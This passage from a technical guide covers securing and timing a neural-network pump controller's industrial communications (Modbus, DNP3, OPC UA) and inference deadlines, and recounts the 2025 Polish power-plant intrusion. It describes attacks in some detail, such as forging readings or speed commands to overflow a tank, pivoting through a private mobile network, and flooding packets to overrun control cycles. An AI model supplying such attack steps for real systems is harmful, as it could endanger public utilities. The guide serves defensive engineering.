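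VECODI limits the number of runs to prevent such copying. This could work for a camera that classifies a few images a day, because a useful copy would need far more queries than that. The pump controller calculates 864,000 speeds a day, so any limit that lets it do its job also allows the copying. If the maker is worried that the model could reveal when the town uses water, it would do better to leave the most revealing readings out of the training data.

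## Protect the readings and commands carried by Modbus, DNP3 and OPC UA

The messages between devices need their own protection because forged readings or commands can still flood the tank even if the model passes every check.

### One reading and one command

The pump's depth sensor has its own pair of wires to the controller. Suppose that the other readings and commands travel over networks, using three common industrial protocols:

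| Journey | Contents | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter to controller | 42.0 litres a second | Modbus |
| Controller to motor drive | Run at 62.0% speed | Modbus |
| Controller to control centre | Water level, pump speed | DNP3, by radio |
| Control centre to controller | New target level, or stop | DNP3, by radio |
| Control centre to business network | Copies of the readings | OPC UA |

The inflow meter stores 42.0 as 420, because a Modbus register holds only whole numbers. The controller requests that register, multiplies the value by 0.1 and passes the result to the model, along with the depth and outflow. The model calculates a speed of 62.0%, and the firmware writes 620 to the drive's speed register.

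An attacker on this network could forge the inflow reading. When the tank is nearly full in a storm, the model should run the pump at 4.1%. If the forged reading indicates dry weather, the model sets the pump to 12.7% instead. The extra 8.6 percentage points raise the water level by about 2.6 mm a minute, enough to rise the 300 mm from the normal maximum to the high-level switch in just under two hours.

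Forging the command works faster. Writing 1000 to the speed register runs the pump at full speed, which covers the same 300 mm in ten minutes. The controller writes the correct speed again 100 ms later, so the attacker has to send a forged command right after each genuine one.

### Modbus and its protected version

Modbus dates from 1979 and remains common because it is simple. A client device sends a request, and a server device answers it. On a serial cable, the command to run at 62.0% takes eight bytes, which hold the drive's address, a code for "write one register", the register's number, the value and a checksum. None of these fields proves who sent the command. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone can calculate the right one for a forged message. Modbus/TCP, the version for ordinary computer networks, has no protection against forgery either.

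Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) specifies a protected version. The Modbus messages stay the same but travel inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. The controller and the drive would connect like this:

1. The controller contacts the drive on network port 802 (plain Modbus/TCP uses 502) and proposes a list of cryptographic algorithms.
2. The drive chooses from the list and sends its certificate, a signed file that links a public key to an identity. It also requests the controller's certificate, and ends the connection if none arrives.
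3. Each device checks that an authority it trusts signed the other's certificate and has not revoked it.
4. They agree on fresh keys, which protect the Modbus messages that follow.

A certificate can also contain one role, such as "Operator". The drive checks that role against a table of rights at every request, and answers a forbidden request with an error code. The pump's drive might use these rights:

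| Role | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Pump controller | Speed, faults | Speed |
| Technician | Everything | Drive settings |
| Monitoring | Speed, faults | Nothing |

The specification recommends this role check but doesn't require it, and each manufacturer designs its own table. A buyer should therefore ask whether the table can limit a role to one register. Modbus uses the same function code to write the speed and the maximum-speed setting, so a drive that checks only the function code would let the controller change both.

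Some provisions of the specification help small devices. A device has to hold a whole TLS message in memory to verify it, and messages can be over 16 KB long, so the specification requires devices to support a limit of 512 bytes. Two devices that have connected before can also resume their session after one exchange of messages, without repeating the slow public-key calculations.

Certificates expire, though, and the specification's sample certificate is valid for one year. With that lifetime, 50 pump controllers and 50 drives would need 100 renewals a year, and a missed renewal could stop a controller from commanding its own motor. The pump also has no trustworthy clock for checking expiry dates. A longer lifetime is reasonable for a link inside one locked cabinet, as long as the utility can remove a stolen certificate from each device's list of trusted certificates.

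Encryption is optional. Leaving it out lets monitoring equipment read the traffic but doesn't shorten the messages. The specification's authentication-only option adds 37 bytes to each message, while its main encrypted option adds 29 because it uses a shorter authentication code.

These protections don't cover a meter on a serial cable. Modbus has no standard security for such cables, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide* (2026). The protocol they propose is still an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which expires after six months unless its editors renew it. Adoption of the protected version of Modbus is limited even on computer networks, because old devices can't support it, according to OT Security Notes' *Modbus* (2026).

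### DNP3 Secure Authentication

DNP3 (Distributed Network Protocol) links control centres to remote equipment, mainly at electricity companies but also at water utilities. Plain DNP3, like plain Modbus, gives a device no way to check who sent a command. An extension called Secure Authentication adds that check.

Suppose the control centre sends the pump a new target level of 3.2 metres. The exchange follows *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011):

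1. The control centre sends the command.
2. The pump controller holds the command without acting on it and returns a challenge that contains fresh random data.
3. The control centre calculates a message authentication code from the command, the challenge and a user number, using a key that it shares with the pump, and sends the code back.
4. The controller repeats the calculation. If the codes match, it changes the target level. Otherwise it ignores the command.

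As in remote attestation, the fresh challenge prevents replay. But the exchange needs two extra messages, so the protocol also has an "aggressive mode" for slow links. In this mode, the control centre sends the command and its code together, using the previous challenge and a number that rises with each message. Every device with Secure Authentication must support this mode and let owners turn it off.

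Three kinds of key are involved:

| Key | Purpose | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys, one for each direction | Authenticating messages | About 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages |
| Update key | Encrypting new session keys | Months or years |
| Authority key (optional) | Encrypting new update keys | Years |

*Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017) gives the figures in the first row, which owners can change. An attacker who obtains a session key can forge messages in only one direction, and only until that key is next changed. An attacker would gain far more from the update key, so each pump needs its own.

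Secure Authentication encrypts only new keys, so anyone listening to the radio link can read the water level and the new target. It authenticates only the messages that a device treats as critical, which always include commands that change an output but may not include readings. The control centre can also challenge readings, and the utility should turn this on for the water level, because an operator who sees a false level may give a genuine command that overfills the tank.

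Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, to test the design against an attacker with full control of the network. They found that the core design meets its aims, and that an attack earlier researchers had reported doesn't work against the standard. But they assumed correct software, perfect cryptography and unpredictable random numbers, which a cheap controller may not generate. They also left out the optional method of changing update keys with public-key cryptography.

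Version 5 of DNP3 Secure Authentication gave each human user a separate update key so that the pump could tell users apart. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019) explains why this failed: the control centre's computer had to hold all those keys, so it could impersonate any user. The DNP technical committee declared the feature obsolete and decided to remove it from version 6. A utility that needs to know who changed the target level should keep that record at the control centre.

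It is harder to say which version of Secure Authentication a buyer should ask for. Version 5 belongs to a 2012 standard that IEEE, its publisher, lists as inactive because no revision appeared within ten years. A revision project has been open since 2015, and IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) would extend it to the end of 2027. Early in 2026, the DNP Users Group (2026), which maintains the protocol, listed version 6 among its current developments. In the same place, the group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* now lists a "DNP3 Security Layer", probably the same work under a new name.

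Meanwhile, products use version 5 of DNP3 Secure Authentication. Rockwell Automation's *Secure Authentication* lists it as the default for one of the company's controllers, which has a setting to turn authentication on or off. A pump bought today should use version 5, and the contract should require the manufacturer to support that version's successor.

Key management may take more effort than the protocol. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found key management especially hard when demonstrating a complete system, because nobody had yet designed the interface between some of the components.

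### OPC UA

OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) mostly connects control-room software, databases and newer controllers. Unlike a Modbus register, which holds only a number, an OPC UA value comes with a data type, a status such as "good" or "bad", and the time of the measurement, and it can include a unit. These details matter for a model. For example, 42 litres a second is a very different inflow from 42 cubic metres an hour.

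Before a client and a server exchange data, they open a secure channel. Each program has a certificate and a list of the certificates it trusts. The two programs use their certificates to prove their identities and agree on temporary keys, which they replace regularly. The channel then runs in one of three security modes:

- **None:** the messages have no protection.
- **Sign:** each message has an authentication code, but anyone on the network can read it.
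- **Sign and Encrypt:** each message has a code, and outsiders can't read it.

The certificate identifies a program rather than a person, so the client also opens a session within the channel and logs in a user with a password, a personal certificate or a token from a login service. Servers can also allow anonymous sessions. Roles determine what the user may do, down to individual values. An analyst in the business office might be allowed to read the pump's speed, while an operator can also change the target level.

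OPC UA also supports publish-subscribe, in which a publisher sends a message once and any number of subscribers receive it. The publisher and subscribers have no secure channel between them, so a key server gives every authorised member of the group the same temporary keys. The publisher uses these keys to sign its messages and, if required, encrypt them. The OPC Foundation specifies publish-subscribe in Part 14 of the standard and roles in Part 18.

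An outsider can't forge such a message, but any subscriber can, because it holds the same keys as the publisher. That is acceptable for copying water levels to several databases. A group that carries pump commands should contain only the sender and the pump, though sending commands through a secure channel is simpler.

### Comparing the protocols

| | Plain Modbus | Modbus/TCP Security | DNP3 with version 5 | OPC UA secure channel |
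|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | None | Certificates on both sides | Shared keys | Certificates on both sides, plus a user login |
| Integrity | Against accidents only | All messages | Critical messages | All messages, except in None mode |
| Confidentiality | None | Optional | New keys only | In Sign and Encrypt mode |
| Replay protection | None | Yes | Yes, for critical messages | Yes, except in None mode |
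| Authorisation | None | Role in the certificate, if the device checks it | Optional roles | Roles for each value |
| Extra sending time on the pump's link | None | 30 ms | 83 ms, or 33 ms in aggressive mode | 33 ms |
| Installed equipment | Very common | Limited | Available, but owners have to turn it on | Common in newer systems, but owners can turn it off |

The times are calculated for a link that carries 960 bytes a second and exclude processing and radio delays. They assume 80 bytes for a DNP3 challenge and reply, 32 bytes for the additions in aggressive mode, and a 32-byte code in OPC UA. The maker should measure the full delay on the real controller and separately test how much time encryption takes within a control cycle. The radio carries target levels and stop commands, for which a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

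Opening a TLS connection can take much longer. If the certificates and other opening messages total 3 KB, it takes over three seconds on the pump's link. With quantum-resistant ML-DSA-87 signatures, two certificates and the two signatures that prove ownership of them total almost 24 KB and take about 25 seconds to send. DNP3's shared keys are an advantage here because Shor's algorithm doesn't break message authentication codes. Secure Authentication is therefore the better choice for the radio link, as long as the utility can manage 50 separate update keys.

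The utility also has to decide what to encrypt. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, applies zero trust to industrial systems. Under this approach, the owner does not trust a device merely for its place on the network, keeps checking identities, and assumes that an attacker is already inside. The guide puts authentication and integrity ahead of encryption, partly because encryption can add delay. It also argues that an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages remain readable. This is true only if the receiver still accepts the messages and raises an alarm, whereas a standard TLS connection would normally fail.

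When owners do encrypt, the guide recommends prioritizing register addresses and function codes, which reveal what a plant is doing, over readings that change frequently. A utility worried about what a long record of readings could reveal can encrypt the whole radio link.

### Why plants leave the protection off

According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and owners often disable secure versions of protocols to simplify installation or keep old equipment working. Those versions have existed for over two decades, the agency said in a February 2026 report quoted by MeriTalk. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) describes CISA's interviews with owners and operators to find out why so few plants use them. In Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, one security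 executive argues that engineers, IT staff and suppliers have to agree on cost, changes and uptime before anyone can turn the protection on.

OPC UA has built-in security, but it protects a server only if it is configured correctly. In 2020, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet for OPC UA servers and found configuration problems on 92% of them. About a quarter had security switched off, and about a quarter lacked access control. Servers exposed to the internet are probably configured worse than average. Several hundred devices also shared one certificate, so anyone who extracted its private key from one device could impersonate the rest. The maker can easily avoid this by creating a separate key in each pump.

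Software flaws can defeat a sound configuration too. CVE-2024-42512, a flaw in the OPC Foundation's own .NET code, let attackers bypass the certificate check on servers that still allowed an outdated set of algorithms. Owners should therefore disable old algorithms as well as enable new ones. Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk showed in 2013 that malformed DNP3 messages could crash products from many suppliers. Authentication is a limited defence against this because a device has to interpret part of a message before it can check the authentication code. The pump's acceptance tests should therefore include malformed messages on every port.

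### Through a private mobile network into a power plant

Many utilities rely on a private network instead of authenticating messages. The attackers who disabled RTUs at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 used a private network to reach a power plant that also supplies heat. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct their route.

The regional distribution company communicated with remote sites through a private access point name (APN), a mobile network reserved for one customer's SIM cards that outsiders can't reach from the internet. For extra safety, the company required all traffic between its network and a wind farm's RTU to use DNP3 over a serial cable. The farm in this case complied, but the company had set no rules for the management interface of the farm's cellular router, which had a second connection to the farm's own network.

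The attackers already controlled the farm's firewall. They logged in to the router through that second connection and, from 18 December, repeatedly scanned the private mobile network. At the power plant they found a WAGO controller whose management page was open to the mobile network and still had the default administrator password. They probably turned on remote login and used the controller as a tunnel into the plant.

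The attackers explored the network for a week and connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day. On 29 December, they stopped the PLCs and the turbine. The plant was undergoing maintenance, so staff first blamed a contractor. Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10.

The attackers also reset seven Moxa devices that connect serial equipment to the network, and gave them unreachable addresses. They opened the management pages of two ABB motor drives, though CERT Polska could not determine what they did there. They tried to reach some Schneider Electric drives but failed, most likely because they used the wrong port. Before leaving, they damaged the WAGO controller's storage so it would no longer start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* links the wider campaign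 to Sandworm, a Russian state-backed group.

To CERT Polska's knowledge, this was the first real attack to enter an industrial network through a private APN. It worked partly because any device on the mobile network could contact any other. In its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), CERT Polska describes this setting as common among the Polish organisations it surveyed and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

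A private network limits who can send messages, but a device on it still can't verify who sent a message. If 50 pumps shared such a network using plain DNP3, someone who broke into one pump's cabinet could command the other 49. If each pump used DNP3 Secure Authentication with its own keys, the keys from that cabinet would not work on any other pump.

Authentication alone might not have protected the power plant, because the WAGO controller had legitimate connections to the plant's control systems and an attacker with administrator rights could have used any keys stored on it. The plant also needed to restrict what that controller could do, since equipment that reports to a distribution company has no obvious need to stop a turbine's PLC.

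CERT Polska advises owners to treat a private APN they don't control like the internet. They should block traffic between devices on it, close management pages and remote login, and allow only the connections the site needs. Owners should treat the pump's radio the same way.

### Gateways for old devices

If an old inflow meter can't support a secure protocol, the utility can put a gateway beside it that receives the meter's plain Modbus messages and forwards them over TLS. CISA recommends this for such equipment. IEEE 1711.1-2025 is a standard for cryptographic protection of serial links in electrical substations (IEEE, 2026).

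A gateway protects only the connection beyond it, as Help Net Security notes. An attacker can still forge messages on the cable between the meter and the gateway, so both should sit in the same locked cabinet. The gateway can also filter requests. If it accepts only "read register 12" from a client with the controller's certificate, nobody can use the connection to change the meter's settings.

The gateway is a computer that someone can attack, like the Moxa devices in Poland. It needs signed firmware, a unique password and a spare unit. If the gateway fails, the pump must keep running without the inflow reading.

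Some gateways also hide a broken meter cable by continuing to send the last value they received. Hours after the storm has begun, the controller still gets the old inflow reading of 42.0 litres a second, in a correctly authenticated message. The maker should test for this by unplugging the meter.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

The maker needs recent readings to retrain the model, and the business office may want them for reports, but neither needs to send commands to the pump. CISA suggests a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A simple design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no software fault or stolen password can send a command back over it.

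The radio link can't use a data diode, because the control centre has to send target levels. The diode belongs between the control network and the business network. It blocks acknowledgements too, so TLS and OPC UA's secure channels can't run through it. A computer on the plant's side has to collect the readings and send them without waiting for answers, for which OPC UA's publish-subscribe messages are suitable. Each message should carry a sequence number so that the receiver can detect gaps. The sender can also repeat every message once or twice to make up for losses.

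A diode doesn't check whether readings are genuine, so if an attacker forges the inflow readings inside the plant, the false values will pass into the next training set. The exported records should therefore include the result of every authentication check. The diode also blocks new models coming from the business network, so they need a separate route, such as the USB procedure for isolated sites.

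### Checks that the model needs

A protocol can show that a reading came from the right meter and that nobody changed it, but the reading may still be old, in the wrong unit or physically impossible. The maker should write down what the model needs from each message and have the firmware check those requirements before every inference.

| Check | Rule for the pump |
|---|---|
| Freshness | The meter's measurement counter has changed within the last second |
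| Quality | The status is "good"; any other status counts as a missing reading |
| Register map | Addresses, units and scales match those in the model's tests |
| Range | The inflow is between 0 and 80 litres a second |
| Rate of change | The depth changes by no more than 100 mm in a minute |
| Output | The controller can write only the drive's speed register, with a value from 0 to 1000 |

Devices need to check separately that messages are recent, because an attacker who can't read or alter TLS messages can still delay them. TLS delivers messages in order and only once, but sets no limit on how late they arrive. DNP3's aggressive mode has a similar gap, so an attacker could in principle hold back a genuine "start" command and release it later, while the session key is still valid. The utility can add an expiry time to such commands or use the full challenge-response exchange for them.

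The pump has no trustworthy clock, so the meter can add one to a counter with each measurement instead of relying on a timestamp. The controller can then tell how old a reading is by counting its own cycles since the counter last changed. Plain Modbus has no standard field for this counter or for a quality flag, so the meter or gateway has to provide both in extra registers. DNP3 and OPC UA can send quality information and timestamps with each value, but the firmware has to act on them, for example by checking for a "bad" status before using the value.

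The register map needs to match the model version. Suppose a technician replaces an inflow meter that reports litres a second with one that reports cubic metres an hour. An inflow of 42 litres a second arrives as 151.2, and the range check rejects it. But 10 litres a second arrives as 36.0, which passes the check. The model would treat this as storm inflow on a dry day, slow the pump and let the tank run low.

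To prevent this, the maker can list every register's address, unit, scale and byte order in a map file, and put that file's hash in the model's signed data next to the interface number. The firmware rejects a model if this hash doesn't match the hash of the firmware's own map. Someone still has to check that the map matches the installed meter, for example by comparing a replacement meter's first readings with those of a portable meter.

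Range and rate checks also catch some forgeries that authentication misses, such as false readings from a stolen meter with valid keys. They won't catch small, plausible changes, so the maker has to test for those before release.

For commands, CISA recommends read and write permissions for individual values in a controller. The pump controller needs permission to write the speed but not the drive's maximum speed. The control centre may stop the pump and set a target level between 2 and 4 metres, but only a technician on site can change those limits. An attacker who takes over the control centre could still waste electricity or stop the water supply, but could not order a level above 4 metres.

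Operators need to plan an exception for emergency access, which CISA considers essential. An expired certificate must not keep anyone from stopping a pump, but accepting unauthenticated stop commands by radio would let an attacker cut off the town's water. A stop button wired to the motor's power supply avoids both problems for anyone at the site. For remote staff, CISA suggests short-lived, closely monitored emergency accounts.

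Control traffic is regular, so its timing can also reveal forged commands. CISA recommends watching for devices that send messages too often, especially where the protocol has no authentication. The pump controller sends exactly ten speed commands a second. An attacker who adds a forged command after each genuine one doubles that rate, so the drive or a passive monitor can raise an alarm without interpreting the commands.

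## Show that the model answers in time

The pump controller has to send the motor drive a new speed every 100 ms, so the maker needs evidence about the slowest cycle. An average inference time doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does a supplier's assurance that the model is "deterministic", because engineers use that word for three different properties.

| Property | For the pump | How a controller can lack it |
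|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | The same readings always give the same speed | The model uses random numbers |
| Bounded response time | The speed always arrives within the cycle | Other software delays the model |
| Predictable failure | After a late answer, the controller does what its designers specified | The controller stops partway through another job |

*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a camera circuit with the first two properties. In simulation, the circuit processed any image in 34.04 ms, and on a real board its scores matched the software model's for all 639 test images. These results don't show what happens if the circuit fails.

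A model that gives repeatable answers can also take an unpredictable amount of time to produce them. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, ran a tiny network a million times on a Raspberry Pi, using TensorFlow Lite. The average run took 0.027 ms, but the slowest took 15.10 ms, about 560 times as long.

### Why a small fixed network is easier to time

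Most software's running time depends on its data, because the data determines which branches the program follows and how often its loops repeat. But the pump's network performs the same multiplications in the same order for every reading. It also uses memory that the firmware reserved at start-up, so it never waits for the system to find free space. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* reports that the control system at the MAST Upgrade fusion experiment also allocates memory only during initialisation and avoids calls to the operating system afterwards.

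Integer arithmetic also helps keep running time consistent. Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022), in *ICSML*, timed one network layer on a PLC, first with its trained weights and then with every weight set to zero. With floating-point numbers, the zeros cut the average time by 9%, although the program performed the same operations. With 8-bit integers, they cut it by only 2%.

Several common features of hardware and software make the timing less predictable:

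| Feature | How it delays the model | What the maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cache, a small fast memory for recently used data | Other work replaces the model's data, which the processor then has to fetch again | Assume the slowest access every time, or use memory with a fixed access time |
| Interrupts, which make the processor drop its current work | A burst of network messages keeps stopping the inference | Limit the interrupts in each cycle |
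| Memory shared between processors | One processor waits while another uses the memory | Give each its own memory, or schedule their access |
| Accelerator, a separate circuit for neural networks | The model waits for data transfers and driver software | Time the whole path, including the transfers |

The 2024 paper *Work-in-Progress* explains that systems combining processors and accelerators aim for average speed, which often makes their timing harder to analyze. Removing the operating system can help. In *AEG* (2026), inference time varied by 0.03% on an accelerator without one, compared with 0.63% on a conventional setup. *MultiVic* (2025) presents a processor design in which each core has its own memory, so the cores can't delay one another. Only the external memory's response time still varies, and the designers have to assume the slowest response.

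### Calculating a bound or measuring one

Static analysis calculates the worst-case execution time without running the program. A tool traces every path through the compiled code, adds up the longest time each instruction could take, and reports the slowest path. This requires code with a limited number of paths and a processor whose timing the tool can model.

Pearce and colleagues wrote a converter that turns a trained network into plain C code with fixed loops. They tested it on a network with 24,320 connections that steers a model racing car and, like the pump's network, has to answer every 100 ms. On a 50 MHz processor designed for timing analysis, the calculated upper bound on the network's running time was 82.83 ms with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions using integers. With floating-point arithmetic, the bound was 3,235 ms because the timing-analysis tool couldn't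 accurately predict how long those operations would take.

A calculated bound can be far above the typical time. If the racing car's bound grew in proportion to the number of connections, a network with the pump's 100,000 weights would have a bound of about 155 ms at 110 MHz. The pump's 8-bit arithmetic should be faster than the library used in that experiment, but a typical time of 20 ms doesn't guarantee a bound below 100 ms.

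The alternative is to measure many runs and add a margin. The firmware can switch one of the chip's pins on when inference starts and off when it ends, while an oscilloscope records the interval. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) prefers this method because it is precise and adds little delay. Software profilers can distort the result. Doumanidis and colleagues found their code ran about twice as fast without one.

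Measurements also show the advantage of fixed code. Pearce and colleagues compared their C code with TensorFlow Lite on the Raspberry Pi (times in milliseconds):

| Connections in the network | TensorFlow Lite, average | TensorFlow Lite, slowest | Fixed C code, average | Fixed C code, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.027 | 15.10 | 0.0023 | 0.06 |
| 840 | 0.048 | 13.07 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
| 24,320 | 0.096 | 2.269 | 0.98 | 1.401 |

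For the largest network, the fixed code was on average ten times slower than TensorFlow Lite, but its slowest run was faster than TensorFlow Lite's. A controller with a deadline should therefore use the fixed code.

Even if none of a million runs is late, the true rate of late answers could be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. The pump runs 864,000 cycles a day, so the controller could still be late two or three times a day. To show by counting alone that it is late less than once a year, the maker would have to test one controller for three years without a late answer.

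The maker therefore has to try to provoke slow runs, for example by sending heavy network traffic during an update. If the slowest run takes 21 ms, the maker might allow 25 ms, but the size of that margin is a matter of judgement. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) both calculate a bound and measure the running code for aircraft software, but they also rely on an added margin to cover delays between cores that share memory.

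### Inference times on microcontrollers and PLCs

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) timed 40 small control networks on a 128 MHz microcontroller. The networks, which balance a pole or fly a quadrotor, took between 10 and 259 microseconds to run, less than 2.6% of the control period. Each network's run time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, about three clock ticks. The largest network needed 7.5 KB of memory, and the pump's model is over 13 times as big.

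Models are harder to run on PLCs because most PLCs don't accept ordinary machine-learning software. The research framework ICSML avoids this problem by running neural networks in Structured Text, a standard PLC language. Structured Text doesn't allow recursion (functions calling themselves) or memory allocation at runtime. These restrictions are inconvenient for developers, but they make it easier to determine how long the program takes to run.

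On a 600 MHz WAGO PLC, each extra layer of 64 neurons added about 1.09 ms to the model's response time. At that rate, a network with the pump's 100,000 weights would take about 27 ms. TensorFlow Lite ran an equivalent network about 29 times as fast as ICSML on the same small computer, partly because PLC compilers are designed more for predictability than for speed. Storing weights as 8-bit integers cut the time for one large layer by 60%.

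A network that doesn't fit into one cycle can run in parts. Doumanidis and colleagues split an image network across 90 ms cycles, and each answer took 13 cycles, or 1.17 seconds. A similar delay would be acceptable for the pump, which raises the water by less than 1 mm in that time, but could be disastrous on a fast machine.

They also tested an attack detector on a PLC connected to a simulated desalination plant. It ran in a 100 ms cycle and used the last 20 seconds of readings. In one test it took five seconds to detect an attack, because enough abnormal readings had to accumulate first. Fast inference therefore doesn't guarantee fast detection. The plant's output was almost the same with and without the detector, which is reassuring but doesn't show that every cycle finished on time.

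Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues ran four learning methods, including a neural network, directly on a Siemens S7-1516 PLC (*Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*). They report acceptable cycle times after adapting the algorithms and writing a faster matrix multiplication library.

Commercial products also run models in or beside the control program:

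| Product | Where the model runs | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Beckhoff TF3800 and TF3810 | Inside the controller's real-time software | Hard real time, in the control program or a cycle of its own |
| Beckhoff Machine Learning Server | In a separate process on the industrial PC | Near real time |
| Siemens TM NPU | On a module with its own AI processor | Separate from the PLC's cycle |

Beckhoff documents the first row. A trade report, Packmedia's *TwinCAT 3*, gives response times under 100 microseconds for smaller networks.

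The server accepts a much wider range of models, but Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* (2021) states that the server doesn't run in hard real time. Beckhoff's *Performance, latencies and configuration* includes communication, server overhead, inference and the wait for the next PLC cycle in the total delay, so a buyer who sees only the inference time will underestimate it. The server also shares processor time with other programs, such as operator screens.

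Siemens runs the model on a module separate from the PLC, although its product page *TM NPU* advertises neural networks "directly within your PLC". The module exchanges up to 256 bytes in each direction with the PLC, including a status bit that shows whether its results are valid. *Technology Module TM NPU* (2023) warns that too much network traffic may stop the module until someone restarts it. The PLC program should check the status bit before using a result. As with the flow meter's readings, a counter in each result would let the PLC recognise an old result.

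### A time budget for the pump

The budget gives each job a normal time and a larger allowance. Except for the 20 ms for inference, the figures are design estimates that the maker has to replace with measurements. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) treats its delay figures for a fusion experiment in the same way.

| Job in each cycle | Normal time | Allowance |
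|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor and meters, and check their values | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Authenticate six messages | 0.7 ms | 2 ms |
| Run the model | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Check the speed and send it to the drive | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Hash a 1 KB slice of the model | 0.4 ms | 2 ms |
| Handle interrupts | 2 ms | 8 ms |
| **Total** | **28.1 ms** | **50 ms** |
| **Reserve** | **71.9 ms** | **50 ms** |

The six messages are a request and a reply for each of the two flow meters and the drive. The hash slice comes after the speed command, so a slow hash can't delay the motor. Even if every job takes its full allowance, the command leaves within 48 ms.

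A silent trial of a new model takes another 25 ms of the reserve, leaving 25 ms. With these allowances, the 137 ms ML-DSA-87 signature check needs at least three cycles instead of two, or at least six during a trial.

### What happens after a missed deadline

A watchdog is a timer that acts if the program doesn't finish in time. According to Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), the S7-1500 PLC allows 150 ms per cycle by default. If the program takes longer, the PLC calls an error routine. The PLC stops if the developer hasn't supplied that routine, or if the cycle is still unfinished after a second period of the same length. A program meant to finish in 100 ms could take 140 ms every time without exceeding the default limit, so the owner should lower the limit.

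Stopping a late program can cause further faults. Schneider Electric's *8313 Excessive cycle time overrun* explains that the system stops a late task immediately, whatever the task is doing. If the task was writing a file, it may leave the file system locked, which can cause other tasks to fail. Clearing the fault requires a controller reset.

The pump's maker can plan a more gradual response:

| Event | Response |
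|---|---|
| The model has no answer 60 ms into the cycle | The firmware abandons the inference and uses the fallback controller's speed |
| Three late answers within a minute | The fallback controller stays in charge and the control centre gets an alarm |
| The firmware doesn't reset the watchdog for 300 ms | The chip restarts |

Abandoning an inference is safe if the model writes only to its own memory, because the next run overwrites the unfinished results. If the controller itself freezes, the drive stops the motor when it no longer receives commands. A drive that instead kept running at the last speed, such as 62%, would raise the water by 300 mm in about 16 minutes.

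### Keeping security work out of the control task

Updates, signature checks and attestation reports should run in a background task that the control task can interrupt. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with a 10 ms control cycle on a Raspberry Pi 5. Calculating an authentication code in every cycle raised the median execution time from 0.13 to 5.4 microseconds. Background signing with quantum-resistant algorithms on the same processor core caused no missed deadlines. One of those algorithms took 31.5 ms per signature on a similar board, so a control task that waited for the signature would have overrun three cycles.

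The tests ran on a processor far more powerful than the pump's. They lasted only 35 minutes (210,000 cycles), but the slowest response was 0.317 ms, which left a large margin. Hashing all the PLC software took between 392 ms and 8.4 seconds, so it should run in the background.

*A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a longer test, in which security software inside a PLC added no measurable delay to a 50 ms cycle over 24 hours. Without the software, the cycle time averaged 50.04 ms with a standard deviation of 0.0142 ms. Over 1.7 million cycles, even a standard deviation that small is consistent with a single cycle being almost 19 ms late. Suppliers should therefore report the longest cycle as well as the average.

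Giving the control task priority isn't enough if it has to wait for something the background task is using, such as flash that an update is erasing. An update may also lock the record of which model to use, and the control task should never wait for that lock.

### Attacks that only cause delay

An attacker can disrupt the pump by delaying its control program, without changing a reading, a command or a weight. In the S7-1500, communication has priority 15 and the ordinary cyclic program has priority 1, so incoming messages interrupt the control program and lengthen its cycle. Developers can give urgent control code a higher priority than communication, though too much high-priority code will slow communication.

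The pump's radio carries only 96 bytes per control cycle, so a flood of messages over it does little harm. The local network is more dangerous because ordinary 100 Mbit/s Ethernet can deliver almost 15,000 of the smallest packets in 100 ms. At 10 microseconds each, handling them would take the controller 149 ms, more than the whole cycle. Authentication doesn't solve this, because the controller still has to spend time rejecting each forged message.

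The firmware should stop accepting packets once handling them has used up the 8 ms allowance for interrupts, and resume in the next cycle. Some genuine messages will be lost, so the controller may have to run without the flow readings, but it can still read the depth sensor, which has its own wires.

Crafted readings can't slow a network that always does the same work, but some optimisations remove this protection. Doumanidis and colleagues tried skipping multiplications by zero. Skipping zero weights doesn't make the running time vary, because the weights stay the same between readings. If the program also skips zero inputs, the time depends on the readings, and an attacker who controls them can slow the model. The maker should therefore set the deadline using readings that allow no skipping.

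The controller should also record its longest cycle time each day and send it to the control centre. If it rises from 30 ms to 70 ms, the controller has not yet missed a deadline, but someone should find out whether the cause is a new model, a failing meter or an attacker on the local network.

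## Keep the plant safe when the model's output is wrong

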